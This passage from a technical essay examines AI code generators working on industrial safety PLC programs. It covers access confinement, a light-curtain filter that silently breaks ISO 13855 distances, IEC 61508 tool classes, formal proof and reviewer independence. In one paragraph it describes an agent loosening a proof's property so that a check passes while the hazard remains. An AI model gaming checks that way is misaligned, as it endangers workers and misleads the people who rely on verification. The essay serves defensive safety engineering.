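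If a plant confines its generator to standard code, level C is more accurate than level D for most machines, because standard code can change how often a safety function has to act. Level D would suit a generator that writes only production reports and cannot send anything to the machine.

Poor interfaces can raise a supposedly confined generator to level B. If the safety program mutes a light curtain whenever `Conveyor_Running` is true, the code that sets this variable determines when the curtain protects people. A generator that writes this code is helping to develop the safety function, whatever its access rights.

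The levels are a slightly awkward fit for agents that write code, since the generator may no longer be in use by the time the machine runs. They still help in deciding how much evidence to require. For level C, the plant has to examine the indirect effects, and for level D it has to show that there are none.

### Four arrangements

A plant can combine several ways of confining a generator:

| Arrangement | What it prevents | Main gap | What it costs |
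|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety controller and project | Edits to the safety program through the generator's project | Signals between the controllers | A second controller and more wiring |
| Account without safety rights | Edits to the safety program by the agent's account | Sessions that an engineer has opened | User management |
| Restricted tool list | Actions that the tools do not offer | General tools, such as a terminal | Some programming |
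| Automatic rejection of builds with a changed safety signature | Loading a changed safety program | Other ways to load the controller | A separate computer and a script |

A separate safety controller is probably worth its price for a new machine with dangerous motion and frequent software changes. Its protection is also the easiest to explain to an inspector, because the generator's project contains no safety program.

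Most existing machines have a combined controller. For these, an account without safety rights works well with a script that automatically rejects code if the safety signature has changed. If an engineer accidentally lets the agent use an open session, the script still detects the changed signature. If the script has a bug, the account still prevents the edit. The account and the script should not share a password or a computer, since one mistake could then disable both.

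Restricting the generator's tool list is useful but offers weak protection on its own. An action that replaces a block by name can replace a conveyor block or, if the engineering tool permits it, a safety block. The tool itself would have to check the block's type and reject any change to a safety block. Omitting such an action, as Zhou and colleagues did for robot safety settings, is a clearer restriction.

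None of the four arrangements stops harmful standard code. A plant could extend the automatic check to the lines that write the standard signals that the safety program reads, and to the drive parameters that affect stopping distances. The script would reject any build that changed them until an engineer had looked at the change. For `Conveyor_Running := Motor_Feedback`, it would also have to check where `Motor_Feedback` comes from. An engineer can trace three such signals in an afternoon, but with thirty, the script would reject so many harmless builds that people would soon want to turn it off.

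## What follows when a generator can edit the safety program

A plant may deliberately give a generator access to the safety program, perhaps because the only engineer who understood the muting logic has retired. It may also discover that an agent has had access all along. The remaining protections for people then depend on whether the generator can only read the program, can draft changes for a person to enter, or can compile, sign and load changes itself.

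### Reading, drafting and loading

A generator with read-only access can tell a technician which condition is keeping the robot from moving, or compare the program with its specification. It cannot edit the program, so its mistakes affect the machine only if a person acts on them. If it wrongly reports that a timer is unused and an engineer deletes the timer, the deletion still requires the password, a new signature and a test.

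With drafting access, the generator proposes a change, and a person enters it, compiles the program and signs it. How carefully the person checks the change depends partly on how it gets into the tool. Redrawing a ladder diagram means entering every contact, while importing a file takes a few clicks. Some manufacturers are making safety code easier to access with ordinary software. B&R, ABB's machine automation division, for example, has made its safety source code freely accessible and protects it with a digital fingerprint, according to Packaging World's *B&R Industrial Automation Platform for Programming Safety Functions*.

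If the generator can also load the safety program onto the PLC, it holds the credentials for both steps, so a correct password is no longer evidence that a person agreed to the change.

| Protection | Reading | Drafting | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-tests, diverse processing, watchdog | Work as before | Work as before | Work as before |
| Safety passwords | Keep the generator from editing | A person decides when to use them | No barrier |
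| Safety signature | Reveals any change | Reveals any change | Reveals a change if someone else keeps the record and compares |
| Review by a second person | As before | More drafts to read | Easy to skip |
| Acceptance test | As before | Due after every accepted draft | Easy to skip, since the new program may already be running |
| Key switch in RUN | As before | As before | Can still block changes, depending on the controller |

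The protections in the top row remain in every case, but they do not detect wrong logic. If the generator can load programs, the protections that still help are those it cannot reach, namely a key, a record on another computer and a person with a test rod.

A plant can also use Siemens' separate passwords to let an agent draft and compile a safety program but not load it into the controller. The agent could then correct its own compiler errors, but a person would still have to load the program.

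### A filter on the light curtain

Loose wrapping film on the pallets keeps fluttering into the robot cell's light curtain, and each time the robot stops. An engineer asks a generator to end these nuisance trips. The generator adds a 200-millisecond filter to the safety program:

`Enable = EStop_OK AND (Curtain_Filtered OR Muting)`

The code is short and tidy, and it does what the engineer asked. `Curtain_Filtered` stays at 1 for 200 milliseconds after the beams break, and the robot does not stop if the film has cleared the beams by then.

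It also makes the robot stop later for a person. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard as:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from the broken beam until the machine has stopped, and C allows for how far someone can reach in before the curtain responds. The usual K for a distance of more than half a meter is 1,600 millimeters per second. Take a cell where T is 0.45 seconds, C is 128 millimeters and the curtain stands 900 millimeters from the robot's nearest position:

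| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time to standstill, T | 0.45 s | 0.65 s |
| K × T | 720 mm | 1,040 mm |
| Required distance, S | 848 mm | 1,168 mm |
| Actual distance | 900 mm | 900 mm |
| Margin | 52 mm | −268 mm |

The filter adds 1,600 × 0.2 = 320 millimeters to the required distance. The curtain has not moved, so a person walking in could now reach the robot about 0.17 seconds before it stops. The original margin would have allowed a filter of about 32 milliseconds.

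The calculation assumes that the beams stay broken, so even 320 millimeters is too little if the interruption is brief. At 1,600 millimeters per second, anything less than 320 millimeters deep, such as an adult's chest, passes through the curtain in under 200 milliseconds, and the robot does not stop at all. Swinging arms and legs will usually keep a beam broken for longer, but that is not a reliable safeguard.

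Most of the obvious checks accept the filter:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiler | Accepts the program |
| Diverse processing | Both calculations agree |
| New safety signature | Valid, though different from the recorded one |
| Simple trip test | Tester holds a rod in the beams and the robot stops |
| Measured stopping time, compared with the distance | Fails by 268 mm |

The trip test passes because a tester who holds the rod in the beams gives the filter time to expire, and can hardly see whether the robot took 0.45 or 0.65 seconds to stop. The signature does show that something has changed, but plant staff then have to know which test to repeat. For any change that delays the stop, they need to measure the stopping time. An instrument records when the beams break and when the robot comes to rest, and someone enters the result into the formula.

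A reviewer could catch the error earlier by comparing the filter's extra 200 milliseconds with a time budget in the safety specification, such as 30 milliseconds for the controller. This comparison isn't possible if the specification contains only "the robot stops when the beams break". A good current model may well be able to apply the formula in ISO 13855 and warn about the delay, but the plant has to supply the curtain's position, which is in a drawing or on the factory floor.

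The filter could reach the machine under any of the three kinds of access. A generator with read-only access might recommend it in a chat window, and an engineer might enter it within minutes. Loading access makes this faster, because the cell could be running with the filter before anyone has looked at the timer.

### Tool classes T1 to T3

IEC 61508 already has rules for software that helps engineers produce safety programs. It divides offline tools, which do not run on the machine, into three classes according to the harm an error in the tool could do.

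| Class | Effect on the safety program | Familiar example | Comparable use of a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output does not contribute to the executable code | Text editor | Explaining a safety block |
| T2 | It tests or checks, so it can miss a fault but cannot create one | Test coverage tool | Writing test cases |
| T3 | Its output contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code | Compiler | Writing safety logic |

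A text editor is in T1 although every line of code passes through it, because a person decides what the lines contain. For T2 and T3 tools, engineers have to assess how much they rely on the tool and how it might fail. For T3, they also need evidence that the tool does what its specification or manual describes, which can come from a history of successful use combined with tests. Without that evidence, they have to control the effects of possible tool errors another way. They also have to reassess each new version.

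A generator that drafts safety logic fits T3 best, even if an engineer types in the result by hand, because "indirectly" in the T3 definition covers a copied draft. The same generator falls under T2 when it writes tests. Unlike a compiler, an agent that does both belongs to both classes at once.

### A tool to qualify or an author to check

Treating the generator as a tool would mean qualifying it with the evidence that T3 requires. This works well for conventional code generators. MathWorks' *Developing ISO 26262 and SOTIF–Compliant Structured Text for Low-Speed Autonomous Vehicles* describes a safety layer that HAN, a Dutch university of applied sciences, designed as a graphical model. Software translated the model into Structured Text for a safety controller, and a certification kit supported the checking. The model specifies what the code must do, so engineers can test whether the translation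 is correct. They also expect the same model and settings to produce the same code a year later.

The request "Stop the nuisance trips" does not specify a fix. The answer might be a 20-millisecond filter, a new bracket for the light curtain or better wrapping, and no specification of the generator could determine which fix is right. A language model can also answer the same request differently at different times, and its supplier may replace it, after which the plant would have to renew its evidence.

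The tool view still has some merit. Tools are classified by what their errors can do, not by how they work, so it would be odd to exempt the least predictable kind of code generator. Qualification also imposes useful habits, such as fixing the version, listing known weaknesses and limiting use. *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety systems, includes tool classification and qualification in its approach to AI. It says that governance should be deterministic even though the model may not be.

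The other view treats a generator as an author, like an engineer. Nobody demands proof that an engineer conforms to a specification. Colleagues review the engineer's program and test the machine, and they can do the same with a generated program. Qt's *Axivion for AI-powered workflows* describes a product built on this idea. Axivion, the company's code analysis software, applies the same rules to all code, regardless of who or what wrote it, and Qt keeps AI out of the analysis so that customers can still qualify the tool. HIMA, a maker of safety controllers for process plants, keeps a similar separation in its engineering tool SILworX, where external plug-ins can connect without affecting the safety functions, according to PCNE's *New Release of Safety-Related Software Tool Set*.

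Treating the generator as an author relies on later checks to find its errors. Code analysis looks for problems such as unused variables and forbidden constructions, so it would not flag a timer wrongly set to 200 milliseconds. An engineer also brings professional training, memories of past accidents and personal responsibility, which a generator lacks.

For safety logic, the author view seems better, because qualified compilers, reviewers and machine tests all come after the draft. It does not work for generated tests, because no later step checks a test that the filter passes. The plant should either treat a generator that writes tests as a T2 tool and measure how many known faults its tests miss, or have a person write the most important tests. It can also apply parts of the tool view to drafts, by recording the model version and the request with each one and repeating a fixed set of trial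 tasks whenever the model changes.

### What the T3 label on Neuron Smart Engineer covers

These questions now apply to a commercial product from Austria, Neuron Automation's Smart Engineer, an engineering tool for safety and standard programs. A June 2026 notice in the company's *News Center* presents it under the line "AI-supported safety engineering with T3-qualified tools up to SIL3". Computer & Automation's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering* calls it a "T3-certified development environment" that combines safety engineering with "AI support up to SIL 3". The company's wording applies the rating to the tools, but a hurried buyer could read the magazine's wording as a rating of the AI.

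An earlier article in the same magazine, Computer & Automation's *Functional Safety*, lists the central parts of Neuron's pre-certified toolchain as the runtime (the software that executes the program), a static code analysis and a test manager, which runs each safety block first in a simulation and then on its target processor. The list does not include AI. The product page, Neuron Automation's *Application Toolkit*, also describes a pre-certified toolchain for functions up to SIL 3 and does not mention AI. The data sheet, Neuron Automation's *Neuron Smart Engineer*, mentions neither AI nor a T3 certificate. In *Functional Safety wird zur Software-Disziplin*, the company's chief executive, Plankensteiner (2026), reports a final concept approval from the certification body TÜV Süd, but it concerns Neuron's hardware-independent safety system.

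The AI was still a research project a month before the launch. FFG's *Transforma* (2026), a report from Austria's research funding agency, describes work on an AI that derives safety logic and matching tests from requirements. Neuron was building it into Smart Engineer as a prototype, and one aim was to make the results reproducible and understandable. The report mentions first results showing less effort and better quality but gives no figures. A picture in Elektroniknet's *KI gestütztes Safety-Engineering* shows that Smart Engineer had an integrated AI extension by July.

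None of these descriptions extends the certificate to code that the AI proposes. It most likely covers the environment and the toolchain, which would process the AI's proposals the same way as an engineer's. Neuron would surely advertise evidence that a language model's safety logic meets the T3 requirements, because that would be a remarkable achievement. The company instead emphasizes human control. Neuron Automation's *AI from St. Pölten makes machines safe* (2026) promises results in seconds that usually take an engineer several days, and adds that "approval and responsibility remain with people".

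A buyer should ask for the certificate's list of components and versions and check whether it includes the AI extension. The list may soon be out of date, because the data sheet also advertises support for all available extensions to Visual Studio Code, a programming editor. An engineer could install another company's AI assistant after the audit.

Computer & Automation's article also claims that users do not have to recertify later changes to safety functions, because the whole toolchain is already certified. That may save paperwork, but the certificate is little evidence that a particular change is safe, as the light curtain filter shows. The timer would probably pass the code analysis. It would also pass the simulation and the processor test if whoever wrote them expected a 200-millisecond filter, and neither test includes the robot's brakes or the position of the curtain.

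### What a proof can settle

Formal proof is the most ambitious way to check a generated safety program. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to it because a small, verified proof checker rejects every invalid proof and forces the model to try again, so it does not matter how often the model writes nonsense. Kleppmann would prefer AI-generated code with a checked proof to handwritten code.

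Much of this has since come true for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The work, done with the company Theorem, removes the old objection that formal proof takes experts years.

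EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs end normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed assertions (checks that programmers wrote into the code). Because the proofs concern compiled code, they would also expose an error that the compiler introduced. Doing the same for a safety PLC would require a model of the manufacturer's processor and firmware, which customers generally do not have.

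Safety programs should be easier to prove things about than most of those libraries. They are short, and they consist mostly of true-or-false values. A timer looks like an obstacle, as it was for Tu and colleagues' model checker. But if the safety program runs every 20 milliseconds, a 200-millisecond timer only has to count from 0 to 10 and an 8-second muting timer from 0 to 400. With five stored on/off values and ten on/off inputs, the number of cases to examine is at most:

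2⁵ × 11 × 401 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 145 million

A computer checking a million cases per second would finish in under two and a half minutes and would cover every possible sequence of inputs, however long. Many guard door and light curtain functions are about this size, but larger programs need cleverer methods because each additional stored value doubles the number of cases.

What the proof then shows depends on the property. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes this point about TLA+, a language for describing systems and their required behavior: to verify a property, somebody first needs to have one. Wayne explains two ways of talking about time that matter a great deal for the light curtain. "Eventually" means now or at some point in the future, and a prime after a name refers to the next state, here the next run of the safety program. Leaving muting aside, an engineer might write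 either of these:

- If the beams break and stay broken, `Enable` is eventually 0.
- If the beams are broken now, `Enable` is 0 in the next run.

Both properties could be described as "the robot stops when the beams break". The "eventually" property holds for the program with the filter, and would hold even if the filter were 200 minutes long. The "next run" property fails at once, and the checker prints the sequence of inputs that breaks it.

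An agent that has to deliver a successful proof can correct the program or loosen the property, and loosening is often easier. It might replace "in the next run" with "within 12 runs", which would seem reasonable because the engineer had asked for a filter. The proof would then be valid even though the light curtain was still too close to the hazard. The plant therefore needs to protect the property file as carefully as the safety program, and the number of runs has to come from the distance calculation.

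Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reach a similar conclusion from practice. They work at Runtime Verification, a software verification company, and welcome AI-written proofs. In one of their examples, a Claude model given a couple of short prompts described a software kit in a proof language and produced 16 corrections. They caution that this finds bugs but doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in choosing the model and specification well.

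Formal proof can determine whether a safety program's logic ever permits movement while the emergency stop is pressed, whether muting always ends on time, and whether two versions of the program behave identically. Someone still has to inspect the machine to check the wiring of the door switch or the wear on the robot's brakes.

### Scarce experts and tired reviewers

The strongest reason to give generators access is a shortage of people who can do the work. Mario Trapp, who leads development of an AI "safety companion" at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, argues in the institute's *Interview with Mario Trapp and Florian Geissler* that growing complexity and shorter development cycles make safety verification hardly manageable by hand. He still wants a responsible person to always check whether the risk is low enough.

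ELISA makes the argument with numbers. Thousands of requirements, designs and tests produce tens of millions of pairs that could contradict one another, and reviewing them by hand would take tens of thousands of working days. The number of pairs among n documents is:

n × (n − 1) / 2

A set of 5,000 documents has about 12.5 million pairs. The robot cell might have 60 requirements, blocks and tests in total, which make 1,770 pairs. Most of these are obviously unrelated, and an engineer can check them all in a few days. The argument from volume therefore applies much more to cars and large plants, and perhaps to a machine builder with 200 variants, than to one cell.

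Consistency matters on small machines too. A generator can check every block against the same twenty questions, including tedious ones such as whether two comparisons of the same door switch hide each other's faults. Its findings may vary between runs, but a missed finding leaves the plant no worse off unless people have stopped checking for themselves. The generator needs only read access to provide most of this benefit.

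Drafting saves time as well, at the price of more reviewing:

faults that reach the machine = changes × share with a fault × share that reviewers miss

As an invented example, suppose engineers make 10 changes to a safety program in a year, one change in 10 has a serious fault, and reviewers miss one fault in 10. Then 0.1 faults a year reach the machine. Now suppose a generator makes changes so easy that the plant makes 100 a year. Only one draft in 20 has a serious fault, but reviewers who read two a week miss three faults in 10, so 1.5 faults a year reach the machine, 15 times as many as before. If reviewers still missed only one fault in 10, the figure would be 0.5. If the plant also still made only 10 changes a year, it would be 0.05, half the original figure. The danger comes from the extra changes people make because drafting is easy. A request to "stop the nuisance trips" is typical,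 because without a generator somebody might have tightened the wrapping film instead.

Errors shared by the code and its checks are harder to detect. Neuron's project derives logic and tests from the same requirements. The test tool from Vector Informatik, a German software company, can now use AI to create tests from requirements, according to eeNews Europe's *VectorCAST 2026 adds AI-driven test creation for safety-critical software*. Both could catch generated code that omits a requirement. But if a generator has first turned the engineer's request into the requirement "ignore interruptions of up to 200 milliseconds", the code, the tests and the proof will all be consistent with that requirement. This goes further than the stalled gripper case in PLCWorld, where the description was correct but both the code and the properties misrepresented it.

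Review can lose its independence without anyone noticing. The machinery standard expects a second person to review the work. When a generator writes the draft, the engineer who requested it may feel like the reviewer because they did not write the code. But that engineer chose the filter's purpose, accepted the explanation and wants the trips to stop, so if they also act as the reviewer, no second person has checked the work.

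### Verification that stays independent

For the light curtain, independent verification can begin before the generator starts work. The person responsible for safety records the controller's maximum response time, 30 milliseconds, and the curtain's distance from the robot, 900 millimeters, where the generator can read but not change them. The generator then uses these limits when drafting its change, and may well propose a new bracket.

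If the generator still proposes a filter, an engineer who did not write the request reads the changed logic before the generator's explanation, because a fluent explanation influences what the reviewer notices. A proof tool checks the draft against properties that people have written or approved. Someone then loads the program with the cell empty, breaks the beams both slowly and quickly, measures the stopping time and records the new signature.

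The full procedure takes perhaps half a day, even for a change that the generator wrote in seconds, so the generator speeds up only part of the job. A plant could save some of that time when a proof shows that the edited program is equivalent to the accepted version, as with renamed variables or a tidier layout. Any change in behavior still needs the full procedure, and the person who approves it should not be the one losing production.

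Plants can also test whether their reviewers are still paying attention. Kim and colleagues tested their benchmark's scoring with deliberately faulty programs, and a plant can test its reviewers the same way by adding a few faulty drafts to the queue, on a copy of the project that nobody can load. A good score is limited evidence, because reviewers who catch 20 out of 20 planted faults could still be missing as many as 14 percent of such faults, at the 95 percent confidence level. If they miss five of the 20, the plant has enough reason to slow the generator down.
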